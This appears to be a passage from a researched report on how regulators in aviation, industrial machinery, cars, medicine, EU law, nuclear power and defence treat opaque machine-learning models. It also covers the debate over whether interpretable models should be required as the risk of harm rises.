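Neither regulator has promised to adopt the standard. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA worries about whether the standard will be ready in time for the new European rules, and wants it to keep covering both aircraft and ground systems. The FAA has a more fundamental objection, that the draft puts too much weight on how developers make a model and too little on testing the finished model.

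### What the FAA wants to measure

The FAA has preferred to learn from real applications before writing general rules. In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, it tells applicants to use existing aviation processes wherever these are adequate. It favours starting with advisory functions at level D, and with settings such as experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights. The first approvals will cover only "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, and not "learning" AI, which continues to change in service.

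In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics of a trained model that applicants should turn into requirements and then support with evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues list these characteristics. The runway examples are illustrations.

| Characteristic | What it covers | Example for the runway detector |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs match the expected answers in the development data | Distance in pixels between detected and true corners |
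| Behaviour | What the model does inside its design domain and outside it | Its output for a clear approach, and for an image with no runway |
| Expected error | Statistical error when the model makes predictions | Typical corner error on new approaches |
| Confidence | A numerical assessment of how good an output is | Probability that a corner is within two pixels of its true place |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the input changes | Movement of the corners when testers add glare |
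| Data completeness | Whether the data cover every valid input | Images for every permitted distance, angle and time of day |

Developers can assess all six without being able to explain the network's reasoning. The list therefore accommodates opaque models better than EASA's objectives, which at level C include working out who needs explanations and how to provide them. But it isn't necessarily easier to satisfy. Completeness is manageable for a model with a few numerical inputs, because engineers can state a range for each one. With camera images, the original problem returns, because nobody can list every way a runway may look.

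According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, certification under the roadmap will still require applicants to show that a system's decisions trace to requirements and that people can understand or oversee them. The "or" leaves room for an opaque model under effective supervision. For a network, applicants would presumably have to trace each requirement to tested behaviour instead of to parameters.

### The cruise-level adviser

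The clearest American example is a function from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. A conventional algorithm can calculate the recommendation but takes a lot of computing, so Collins replaced it with a compact neural network. The pilot always decides whether to follow the recommendation, so the function's design assurance level is D. Collins and the FAA chose a low-risk function so that they could concentrate on what evidence a neural network needs.

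They used an issue paper, the FAA's usual way to settle a novel certification question for a particular project. Collins began with a white paper that covered:

- the network's design, its intended use and the conditions in which it would operate;
- the training data, how Collins had collected and selected them, and the tools and settings used for training;
- test results to show that the network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability and the criteria for the advisory function.

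The two sides then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing airworthiness requirements, and the FAA approved an issue paper recording the method. The method applies to several Technical Standard Orders, the FAA's minimum standards for particular types of equipment. Being only one part of a larger piece of software did not entitle the network to any relief from the normal assurance requirements.

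Bezzecchi and colleagues mention no saliency maps, analysis of internal features or other account of how the network arrives at an altitude. Opacity seems to have mattered little because of the task Collins chose for the network. A poor recommendation would mostly waste fuel, and a pilot can judge an altitude against the flight plan, the weather and the aircraft's weight without knowing how the network produced it.

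The older algorithm probably helped as well. If the network imitates it, engineers can run both on as many flight conditions as they like and compare the answers, without labeling data by hand. The ACAS Xu developers had the same advantage with their table of collision-avoidance advice. EASA sets developers two objectives for such cases: to establish how accurate the original model is, and to deal with the extra uncertainty that the imitation introduces. A runway detector has no older algorithm to imitate, so its developers would not have this source of correct answers.

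Bezzecchi and colleagues conclude that developers can certify new machine-learning functions under existing processes if they supply enough data and analysis. Cofer works for Collins, so this is partly the company's assessment of its own project, but the FAA's approval of the issue paper supports the conclusion for a function of this kind. Bezzecchi and colleagues cite no comparable American agreement at level C, where the lack of readable code would matter more.

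## What do the rules for cars, machinery, medicine, nuclear plants and defence require?

Regulators outside aviation also rarely refuse a model just because nobody can explain it. In all the sectors below, they expect more evidence when a failure could do more harm, though each sector measures that harm differently. Developers usually have to consider how far people can understand the model, but approval does not require a full account of its inner workings. Developers can instead rely on other evidence or protection, such as a separate protective device in a factory or a clinical trial in medicine.

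### Machinery and general industry

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, separates the equipment that could hurt someone from the safety functions that keep it safe. A metal press is equipment, and the circuit that stops it when a hand crosses a light beam is a safety function. Engineers work out how much the safety function must reduce the risk, and this determines its safety integrity level (SIL). For a function in continuous use, SIL 1 requires fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour and SIL 4 fewer than 10⁻⁸.

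The current edition dates from 2010, before deep networks were common, and its software part advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 or above. In January 2024, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety that offers guidance but sets no requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

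Under TR 5469, engineers first put the model in a technology class. Class I covers models that they can develop and review under existing safety standards. Class II covers models for which those standards are not enough, but other known methods can show that the model has the properties safety requires. Class III covers models for which no known method can show this.

A model's opacity affects its class. Engineers can treat a model as Class I if they can analyse and verify its learned parameters, or if they extract what it has learned and check it against engineering knowledge. The parameters of a deep network are usually too complex for this, so most deep networks belong in Class II or III.

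Engineers then decide how directly the AI affects safety:

| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and able to make decisions automatically |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but unable to make decisions automatically, as with some diagnostic tools |
| B1 | Used only to develop the safety system, where the resulting function can make decisions automatically |
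| B2 | Used only to develop the safety system, with no automatic decisions |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly |
| D | Outside the safety function and isolated from it |

At levels A1 to C, a Class I model follows the existing standards, a Class II model must also meet an "appropriate set of requirements", and a Class III model has no accepted route. At level D the class makes no difference, because the isolation protects the safety function whatever the model does. The model may therefore be completely opaque and may keep learning in service.

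The difference between C and D is easy to overlook. Suppose a neural network steers a warehouse robot, and a conventional laser scanner stops the robot when someone is too close. If the robot comes too close to someone once a day, and the scanner fails once in 1,000 times, it will fail to stop the robot about once in 1,000 days. If retraining makes the network steer worse, so that the robot comes too close ten times a day, the same scanner will fail to stop it about once in 100 days. The network is outside the safety function, but it is at level C because a change to it can make the robot ten times as dangerous.

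### A robot that stops for people

TR 5469 works through a harder case, in which the robot's safety stop depends on a neural network. Cameras send images to the network, which estimates the distance to everything in view. Conventional software turns these distances into a three-dimensional scene, checks whether anything is too close, and stops the motor if so.

The network is at level A1 because its output can trigger or prevent a stop without anyone's approval. The software around it can follow existing standards, but the trained network can't. The engineers therefore list the properties the network needs and find suitable methods to demonstrate each one, which puts it in Class II.

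The grid itself gives no pass mark for a Class II model at level A1. The engineers have to build one:

1. They define a correct output for single pixels, whole images, sequences of images and the full data set.
2. They connect these measures to the performance that existing standards demand of safety sensors.
3. They test combinations of conditions as well as one condition at a time, and have someone independent review the results.
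4. They decide in advance how much testing is enough.

The list of properties includes interpretability, but in the example the network's results only have to be understandable to people and match the safety requirements. A picture of distances meets this test easily, since anyone can compare it with a measured room. The list also includes transparency, which requires the engineers to understand the model's components and justify their design choices. Neither property requires them to explain what any individual parameter does.

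If the stop function needed SIL 2, it would have to fail dangerously less than once in a million hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about 3 million hours without a failure. A thousand robots running day and night could do that in 125 days, with laser scanners protecting people in the meantime. An airline would need much longer to collect such evidence.

ISO and IEC considered requiring explanations more generally, but judged it "currently impractical" to enforce a sufficient explanation for every Class II system. They recommend instead that developers formally assess how interpretable a model is, taking the risk into account. Heatmaps of a network's internal activity can help engineers find the cause of a decision. But understanding the middle layers doesn't show that the network is safe, because something unexplained may happen in the other layers.

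Three kinds of protection can make up for the model's weaknesses. According to *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022), slides on a draft of the report, designers can provide a simpler backup without AI, or a supervisor that keeps the AI's actions within safe limits. If neither is possible, they need several learned models that vote, plus a safety reserve. The voting models should be as different from one another as possible.

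### More proof for greater risk

TR 5469 gives unusually concrete examples of how evidence of robustness should grow with the requirements. The examples are in an annex and come from an earlier guideline, in which each level adds to the evidence from the one before.

| Requirements | Robustness of the model | Coverage of the test data |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Training methods that limit over-fitting, repeated tests on different parts of the data, and trials of different model sizes | Examples of each major risk factor and of serious combinations |
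| Middle | Training on damaging inputs, smoothing, and searches for inputs that cause errors | In principle, every pair of values for the most relevant risk factors |
| High | Measurement of the largest disturbance the model can safely withstand, and formally checked training or smoothing | A justified standard, such as every combination of three values |

The approach in the last column takes much less work than testing every combination. If ten factors, such as lighting and floor colour, can each take five values, there are 9.8 million complete combinations. But there are only 1,125 pairs of values, and each image covers 45 of them, so a few dozen well-chosen images can cover every pair. Covering every combination of three values takes more than 125 images. Demonstrating a low failure rate would still take far more images.

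The annex doesn't connect the three levels to particular SILs, so an engineer and an assessor could still disagree about whether a SIL 2 function needs formal checks. The higher levels require stricter proof, but no more explanation of how the network works. Even at the highest level, engineers have to know how much disturbance the network can withstand, but they don't have to know why it can withstand that much.

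### The next edition of the industrial rules

ISO and IEC are turning the guidance into a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. They dropped a single-document project in May 2024, and the work now has several parts. Part 1 will contain requirements, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. Part 3 will contain examples. It was still a committee draft when comments closed in April 2026, according to the ISO/IEC record for *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*.

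The specification will matter most through its link to the third edition of IEC 61508. A draft that BSI published for comment, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems. Part 1*, applies the standard directly to Class I algorithms, but to Class II algorithms only in combination with TS 22440. For Class III algorithms, it lets engineers apply SILs to the hardware that runs them. If the final edition keeps this wording, an opaque Class II model will have a formal route to approval under the main industrial standard, but the route will be incomplete until TS 22440 is finished.

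In June 2026, IEC registered the final text of the new software part for approval. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the whole edition. Until then, the 2010 edition remains in force.

### Cars

ISO 26262, the main standard for electronic faults in cars, uses three ratings to set how thorough the evidence must be. Engineers rate how badly people could be hurt (1 to 3), how often the car is in a situation where the failure matters (1 to 4), and how hard it would be for the driver or others to avoid harm (1 to 3). A total of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest level, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Lower totals need only ordinary quality management.

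Suppose a network that finds lane markings wrongly steers a car out of its lane on a motorway. People could die, so severity is rated 3. Cars spend much of their time on such roads, so exposure is rated 4. More than nine in ten drivers would correct the steering in time, but too few for a lower rating, so controllability is rated 2. The total is 9, which makes the function ASIL C. A driverless car has nobody to correct the steering, which raises controllability to 3 and the level to D. The amount of evidence the network needs therefore depends on the driver's ability to intervene, but the network's opacity isn't part of the calculation.

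Drivers can also make things worse by intervening. In an example from TR 5469, a driver who hasn't noticed black ice takes over from an automated car because they don't understand why it is driving so cautiously. A warning about the ice might have prevented this, and would not have required explaining the network's reasoning.

A learned model can be dangerous even when every component works as designed. For example, a pedestrian detector may overlook someone in an unusual costume. ISO 21448 covers such cases. Developers look for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, reduce the risk from those they find, and test for others they haven't thought of. They also have to set a criterion for how much risk may remain. The standard has an annex on machine learning.

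Much of the evidence concerns the data, as it does for runways. In TR 5469's car example, two people independently mark the lane boundaries in each image, and a third marks a random tenth of the images again. This lets assessors estimate how reliable the labels are.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, covers safety requirements, data quality, protective design, testing, and the evidence for an argument that the whole system is safe. An explanation of the model's behaviour could be part of that evidence, but developers can also argue from tests and the car's design.

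ISO is already extending PAS 8800. In February 2026 it listed proposals for two new parts, on definitions and general requirements. DIN, the German standards body, records that work began in June on two reports, one about applying PAS 8800 to real cases and one called *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*. The second title suggests that car makers still lack agreed ways to measure some of what they are supposed to show.

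UL 4600, an American standard for driverless products, is built around the safety case. It contains long lists of hazards and common mistakes, and developers have to address each relevant item or justify leaving it out. It doesn't prescribe a type of model or a failure rate. Developers also have to choose measurements that would reveal a false claim in the safety case once the cars are on the road. For example, if they claim that the detector misses fewer than one pedestrian in 10,000, they need a way to notice when it misses more. These measurements are especially useful for an opaque model, because its developers are less able to predict where it will fail.

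### Medicine

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes by risk, and the class largely determines how much evidence a manufacturer must submit. The FDA weighs a device's probable benefits against its probable risks, so it can accept a model that makes mistakes fairly often if patients are better off with the model than without it.

In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes and gives a result without a specialist interpreting the image. The main evidence was a trial with 900 patients at ten primary-care sites. The device identified about 87 per cent of patients who had more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 90 per cent of the others. Missing one case in eight would be unacceptable in an aircraft system, but it is easier to accept here because many people with diabetes never have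 their eyes examined. Patients with a positive result are referred to a specialist and the others are advised to return in a year, so a missed case can often be caught later.

The FDA treats explanation as one part of transparency. In 2024, it published principles with the Canadian and British regulators under which users should receive appropriate information about a device's purpose, development and performance, and about its logic "when available". A manufacturer whose model's logic can't be explained can still meet the principles, but must disclose how well the model works and for whom.

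In the United States, whether a medical program explains its recommendations can determine whether the FDA regulates it. The law exempts some software that advises doctors, provided that the doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations and don't have to rely mainly on the software. Programs that analyse medical images don't qualify. The law doesn't forbid an opaque program that recommends a drug dose, but the FDA will probably regulate it.

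In England, the National Health Service (NHS) requires safety cases for health software. Under the standard DCB0129, the manufacturer lists the ways in which the software could harm patients and argues that it has controlled the risks. Under DCB0160, the hospital or other organisation that installs the software does the same for its own setting. Neither standard requires an explanation. However, if a manufacturer relies on doctors to catch the model's errors, it has to show that they can. The trials with radiologists described earlier suggest that giving doctors an explanation doesn't guarantee that they will catch the errors.

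### European law

The EU's AI Act classes certain uses of AI as high-risk across many sectors. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, these include safety components in critical infrastructure, such as transport, and in products such as surgical robots. The classification depends on the system's purpose, so the same duties apply whether its model is interpretable or opaque.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires a system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use that output appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy, limits and foreseeable risks. They must also describe its ability to explain its output, but only "where applicable".

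Article 14 requires effective human oversight, in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, resist the tendency to rely on it too much, and override or stop it. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Developers may achieve robustness through redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans.

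Suppose a network warns the operators of a gas supply that pressure in a pipe will soon be too high. They can interpret the warning if they know what the network predicts, how often it is wrong and when not to trust it. On a plain reading of Article 13, the supplier could provide this information even if nobody can follow the network's inner workings. But if the network recommended closing one of forty valves and the operators had no way to judge the choice, the supplier would struggle to show that the operators could oversee it effectively.

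The Commission's main concern about opacity is fairness. For example, people who apply for a job or a public benefit may be unable to tell whether an AI system has unfairly disadvantaged them. Article 86 contains the Act's clearest right to an explanation. It covers some decisions that seriously affect people, but excludes safety components of critical infrastructure such as the gas network.

Articles 13 to 15 also don't apply directly to cars or aircraft, which have their own European approval laws. The Commission must take the same requirements into account when it makes new rules under those laws.

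The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The amending law came into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure, now have until 2 December 2027, and systems built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028.

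Missing standards were one reason for the delay. If a developer follows an official harmonised standard, the system is presumed to comply with the law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one such standard as published, on quality management, and the others as still in development. Until those are published, developers have to make their own case for what "sufficiently transparent" or "appropriate" robustness means for an opaque model.

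### Nuclear plants

Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), is still working out its approach to AI. It commissioned the safety consultancy Adelard to describe the problem, and the resulting report, *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework*, came out in March 2026. The report is advice to the regulator, so operators don't have to follow it.

According to Adelard, developers of learned models often have no full specification of what the model should do, and nobody can follow how it reaches a decision. These problems reinforce each other, and both make it hard to predict what could go wrong. Testing can't fully compensate, because without a full specification testers don't know which cases to test.

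Adelard starts with the whole system, including its operators, and then analyses the AI component. This approach can support a safety case if the plant can tolerate the component's uncertain reliability. For example, a network used to find cracks in inspection images might be acceptable if engineers also inspect the parts by other means. Adelard expects many early uses to be in design and maintenance, where people can often check an output before acting on it. It considers models that keep learning in service much harder to justify, because the operator would have to show that every possible change in behaviour was safe, which is probably infeasible in most cases.

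British nuclear practice already provides for software that can't be fully trusted. The ONR expects the case for a computer-based safety system to have two parts, one showing that the developers built it well and the other based on independent checks of the finished product. A model's opacity weakens the first part most. Separate protection still has to supply any reliability that the case can't demonstrate for the software.

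In September 2024 the ONR and its Canadian and American counterparts published a joint paper on developing AI for nuclear uses. The paper is only a set of considerations, so an operator still has to satisfy each country's own rules.

### Defence

Britain's Military Aviation Authority (MAA) has the most direct guidance on what testing can and can't do. Its October 2025 notice, *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (MAA/RN/2025/04), covers AI that can affect an aircraft's flight path, engines or safety features.

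The MAA wants developers to set clear performance targets and to demonstrate them with a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure. Confidence is separate from the target. For a limit of one failure in 1,000 hours, 3,000 failure-free hours give 95 per cent confidence, and about 6,900 give 99.9 per cent. A more dangerous function may call for both a stricter target and more confidence that the system meets it.

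Where AI replaces a person or an older system, the MAA may accept it if it performs at least as well overall. Suppose crews miss one approaching drone in 20, which is acceptable for the operation. If a detector finds all of 59 independently chosen drones, testers can be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than one in 20. This comparison is useful for an opaque model because testers don't need to explain how the model or the crews detect drones.

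But the MAA doesn't accept testing as a replacement for development assurance, because nobody can test an AI system in all foreseeable conditions. It expects developers to acknowledge that the system may behave unexpectedly and to protect against this. It recommends models that stay fixed after training, and designs that make the AI less critical, such as conventional monitors that limit the behaviour of the whole system. For drones with adaptive systems, it also mentions manual overrides and "kill" switches.

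The notice refers developers to the Ministry of Defence's five ethical principles for AI, one of which is that the relevant people must understand a system and its outputs to an appropriate degree, but it doesn't require a particular explanation method. For air safety, the Military Aviation Authority (MAA) singles out reliability instead. A developer who can't meet an existing standard has to agree an approach with the MAA, preferably early in the design, and include the uncertainty about the model's risks in the safety case.

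### Why the sectors differ

| Sector | What sets the depth of evidence | Is an explanation of the model mandatory? | What can stand in for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery and industry | SIL, together with the technology class and usage level | No; developers should assess interpretability in line with the risk | A conventional backup, a supervisor or diverse models, plus extra testing and verification |
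| Cars | Severity, exposure and controllability, plus a limit on remaining risk | No | Independent sensors, scenario testing, a safe stop and monitoring on the road |
| Medicine | Device class in the US, and the balance of benefit and risk | No, but it can exempt some American software from regulation | Clinical trials, clear information about performance, and review by a clinician |
| High-risk AI in the EU | The system's intended purpose, then its risk and context | Users must be able to interpret outputs; no general duty to explain the inner workings | Information about limits, effective oversight, and backup or fail-safe plans |
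| British nuclear plants | The consequences of failure and how much the plant relies on the system | No specific rule for AI yet | Independent protection, other inspections and trained operators |
| British military aviation | The risk associated with failure | Appropriate understanding, with no set method | Conventional monitors, overrides and comparison with existing performance, alongside development assurance |

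The available fallback accounts for much of the difference, because designers have to prove more about the model when it is harder to reach a safe state without it. A warehouse robot can stop, usually with no consequence worse than a late delivery, so its designers can base most of the safety case on a device that cuts the power. A car can also stop, but not safely in every lane, and an aircraft can't stop in flight.

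People's role in preventing harm also varies. A doctor can often order another test before acting on a diagnosis, so a second opinion may protect the patient better than an explanation of the network's reasoning. A driver has a second or two to react, and ISO 26262 gives credit only for what drivers can do in that time. The AI Act relies more on human oversight than the other rules do, so it includes more requirements on what users must be able to understand.

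The benefit lost by refusing a model matters most in medicine. If a clinic has no eye specialist, rejecting a screening device that misses one case in eight may mean that nobody finds the seven it would have caught. A nuclear plant usually has a conventional shutdown system that already works, so replacing it with an opaque network would add risk for little gain. But refusing the vision system of a robot that cleans up a contaminated building might mean sending in a person.

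## Should the demand for explanation rise with the danger?

Regulators generally ask for more evidence as the possible harm grows, but they rarely settle how much of that evidence must be explanation. People have given four answers. Some would keep opaque models out of dangerous uses, and others would accept any model that has proved reliable. A third group wants more of every kind of evidence as the possible harm grows, and a fourth wants a separate argument for each system.

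### Keeping opaque models out

The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots in Europe, takes the first position together with IFALPA, the international pilots' federation. ECA and IFALPA's *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, published in December 2025, calls a "black box" unsuitable for aircraft, safety systems, air traffic control and maintenance if people can't understand or trace how it works. The argument has three steps:

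1. AI that affects safety must meet the same standard as any other aviation system.
2. Inspectors can't hold a system to that standard, and investigators can't learn from its failures, unless people can see how it produces its output.
3. Nobody can see this in an opaque model.

The second step is too strong at level D, where even ordinary software gets little internal review. The pilots have a better case from level C upwards. They also want investigators to be able to reconstruct what a system showed its operator. Engineers can do this for a frozen network by recording its inputs and replaying them, although the replay doesn't explain why the network gave that output.

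ECA and IFALPA also argue that pilots are responsible for the outcome of a flight, so they need matching control and understanding. They conclude that an AI system should only offer options, show how it selected them and leave the choice to the pilot. But a list of options may protect pilots less than the two associations expect. In the radiology experiment described earlier, doctors who saw five possible diagnoses accepted a wrong first suggestion far more often than doctors who saw only one.

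Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, reaches a similar conclusion without relying on aviation standards. Rudin's first premise is that an interpretable model can usually match an opaque one, at least when each input has a clear meaning, such as age or blood pressure. Let L(f) be the error of a model *f*, and L* the error of the best known model. The models that are nearly as good form the "Rashomon set":

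{f : L(f) ≤ L* + ε}

Limited data often can't separate many quite different models, so this set may be large, and a large set probably contains a simple model. Finding that model can take a lot of computing. One method searches for the model with the lowest value of

(share of training cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it corrects at least one training case in 100.

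On data from Florida, this method produced three rules about age, sex and past offences. They predicted who would be arrested again about as well as COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use. COMPAS needs more than 130 answers about each person, so if people enter 1 per cent of them wrongly, about 73 per cent of the forms will contain at least one mistake.

This comparison shows that a simple model can be enough, but COMPAS is a black box mainly because its owner keeps it secret. Rudin says its documentation suggests that people could understand it if they could see it. Rudin's work on failures in New York's electricity grid is a better example. On a fixed data set, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent. The team gained more by reading the models, which exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from.

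Rudin's second premise is that explaining an opaque model afterwards is no substitute for using an interpretable one, because the explanation may differ from what the model computes. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even an approximate explanation can help doctors understand a model and make better decisions with it. The trials described earlier give this claim mixed support.

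Rudin considers a rule against deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require developers to report how well interpretable models do on the same task. Neither version forbids a black-box runway detector that no interpretable model can match. Rudin had not found a high-stakes task that needed a black box, but the applications Rudin lists are in health, justice, energy and finance, where the data mostly come in tables.

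A regulator would also have to decide which models count as interpretable. *No silver bullet* objects that the term has no rigorous definition and will probably never have one that everyone accepts.

### What an interpretable model costs in accuracy

How many opaque models Rudin's rule would exclude is an empirical question. For tables of data, such as patient records, several studies support Rudin. Zschech and colleagues compared five kinds of additive model with six traditional machine-learning models and found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability, according to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Members of the same group followed it with *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2026). *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) describes that comparison as strong evidence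 against a trade-off.

Results from a benchmark called TabArena are less favourable. It rates methods on 51 data sets with Elo scores, the system that chess players use, in which a larger gap means that the higher-rated method wins more often. The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) is a modern relative of the additive models that Caruana used for pneumonia. These are some of the scores in *TabArena* (2025):

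| Method | Can people read it? | Elo score | How much lower the best method's error was, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP, a neural network, tuned and combined | No | 1569 | 6.4% |
| LightGBM, many decision trees, tuned and combined | No | 1532 | 8.3% |
| CatBoost, many decision trees, default settings | No | 1432 | 9.0% |
| EBM, tuned and combined | Yes | 1292 | 14.4% |
| EBM, default settings | Yes | 1202 | 16.0% |

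By the usual Elo formula, RealMLP would beat the best version of EBM about 83 per cent of the time, and untuned CatBoost would beat it about 69 per cent of the time. The differences in error are less dramatic, as the best method's error would typically have been about 8.6 where EBM's was 10.

Newer opaque models have probably widened the gap. Tabular foundation models are networks trained on many tables that can immediately make predictions about a new one. In *TabPFN-3.5* (September 2026), EXAONE-Tabular scores 365 points more than a tuned CatBoost, which corresponds to beating it about 89 per cent of the time. The paper's own model, also called TabPFN-3.5, scores higher still. By November, *TabAbax* (2026) ranked another tabular foundation model, Kumo-Tabular, above the standard version of TabPFN-3.5.

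These findings are compatible with the studies that found no strict trade-off, because those studies compared additive models with older alternatives. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes additive models as competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small datasets. They lose accuracy when the answer depends on combinations of many inputs.

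The choice of interpretable model matters too. Billa and colleagues tested nine interpretable methods on 137 data sets where the answer is a number, and seven on 79 data sets where it is one of two categories. EBM and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, did best at predicting numbers. For categories, the best method varied from one data set to the next, and they couldn't reliably predict which. So a developer who has tried only one interpretable model hasn't shown that the task needs an opaque one.

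In a safety case, it may be worth accepting some loss of average accuracy to get a readable model, because the more accurate model can be more dangerous, as in the asthma case. But a readable model isn't necessarily correct. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) reports that additive models with similar accuracy can show quite different curves, so a doctor who approves one model's curves may be approving only one of several patterns that fit the data.

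### Interpretable models for images

Images are harder because a single pixel means little by itself. One approach, the concept bottleneck, makes a network identify things that people recognise before it gives an answer. A runway detector of this kind might first score an image for "white edge lines" and "runway number", then combine the scores in a sum that a person can check.

*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that such models are often less accurate than opaque ones. Some developers recover the lost accuracy by letting extra information bypass the concepts, but part of the answer then depends on information nobody can interpret. The paper instead proposes using an opaque model as a teacher during training, so that the finished model still relies only on the concepts.

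*Enhancing Interpretable Image Classification Through LLM Agents and Conditional Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) narrowed the average gap to 2.4 per cent against one kind of opaque model and 3.5 per cent against another. It also describes a test in which models still classified images accurately when their 512 "concepts" were random words. A concept's name may therefore reveal little about what the network has detected. *Uncertainty-Aware Information Pursuit for Interpretable and Reliable Medical Image Analysis* (2025) warns of a related problem, information leakage, in which signals unrelated to the named concepts reach the final answer through them.

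Rudin prefers networks that compare parts of a new image with parts of training images. To identify a sparrow, such a network might match the bird's head and throat to those of sparrows in the training images. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the opaque networks they were built from. But *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (2025) found that the original version of these networks often used much the same part of the object for all its comparisons.

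In both designs, a deep network still decides whether a patch of the image contains an edge line or resembles a sparrow's head, and nobody can follow that step. Reviewers of a runway detector could see how it combined its findings, but glare and haze are more likely to cause errors in the findings than in how they are combined. Rudin's rule would still be useful because it would require developers to try an interpretable design and report any loss of accuracy.

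### Accepting a model because it works

The philosopher Alex John London defended the opposite position in 2019, using medicine as his example. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain.

London argues that medicine knows so little about causes that a convincing explanation of why a treatment works may be false, and acting on it can hurt people. Surgeons long removed as much breast tissue as possible because theory suggested this would stop cancer from returning, until trials showed the theory was wrong. A well-run trial directly tests whether something works. If an opaque model does better in such a trial than the alternatives, a hospital that chooses a less accurate model because people can understand it will miss more diagnoses. London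 therefore wants regulators to require careful testing for each specific use and to limit the model to uses for which it has passed.

Others agree at least in part. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* cites Watson and colleagues for the view that doctors must use whatever gives the best results on average, even if it is opaque. According to HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues point out that the opaque model still makes the decision when an explanation is added afterwards. The review *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* finds a compelling case against unexplained models that act autonomously, but not against all unexplained medical AI.

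The argument for accepting a black box on the strength of trials gets weaker the rarer its failures must be shown to be. If none of the patients in a 900-person trial like IDx-DR's suffers a particular serious harm, the result shows with 95 per cent confidence only that the harm affects fewer than about one patient in 300. That uncertainty is often acceptable in medicine because the benefit is large, each mistake usually harms one patient, and doctors can stop using a treatment when reports of harm come in. Passengers would gain much less from a network that lands an aircraft slightly more smoothly than the existing autopilot, and a single failure could kill hundreds of them. Nobody could run the three billion hours of trials needed to show that such failures are rare enough.

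London's reasoning also depends on the field. London accepts that explanations can support trust in structural engineering, where experts know the causes well enough to explain why a bridge will stand. Keeping an aircraft level is a similar problem, because engineers understand the physics. Recognising a runway in haze is more like medicine, because nobody has a complete theory of how to do it.

Conventional flight software never went through three billion hours of trials either, as a defender of London's position could point out, but its readable code helped make up for the missing trials. An opaque model needs a substitute for readable code, such as a formal proof or an independent monitor, and a safety case that depends on one of these no longer rests on a record of reliability alone.

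### Pilots are opaque too

London also points out that doctors' judgement is opaque. Nobody can trace a diagnosis through a doctor's brain, and the reasons people give for a decision may be ones they thought of afterwards. The same is true of pilots, so if opacity alone disqualified a network, it would seem to disqualify pilots too.

Licensing explains only part of the difference. An examiner watches a pilot fly for a few hours, and a regulator could easily give a network a much longer test. The regulator could also limit the network to certain conditions, as a licence limits what a pilot may fly.

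A short flying test works because the examiner already knows a lot about people. Pilots have the same kind of eyesight as the examiner, much the same common sense, and familiar weaknesses such as tiredness. A pilot who can find the runway at three airports will almost certainly recognise one at a fourth, which the invented detector trained at only three airports could not do. The same number of good landings is therefore much stronger evidence about a person than about a network.

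Pilots' mistakes also vary more, because each pilot has a different history, whereas all aircraft that carry the same network share its faults. The second pilot in the cockpit may notice what the first has missed.

Accountability also matters. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* argues that people can properly challenge a decision only if they can question the reasons for it. After an incident, an investigator can ask pilots why they continued an approach and compare their answers with the recordings. The regulator can then order more training or withdraw a licence. The European Cockpit Association's *Safeguarding Pilot Authority as a Cornerstone of Air Transport Safety* calls the pilot the "safety conscience" of air transport because the pilot makes decisions independently.

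A network's developers should be able to justify their own choices to a regulator or a court, even if they can't explain a particular output. McDermid and colleagues note that developers choose the training data and the balance between different kinds of error. For example, they may let a driverless car raise more false alarms so that it overlooks fewer pedestrians.

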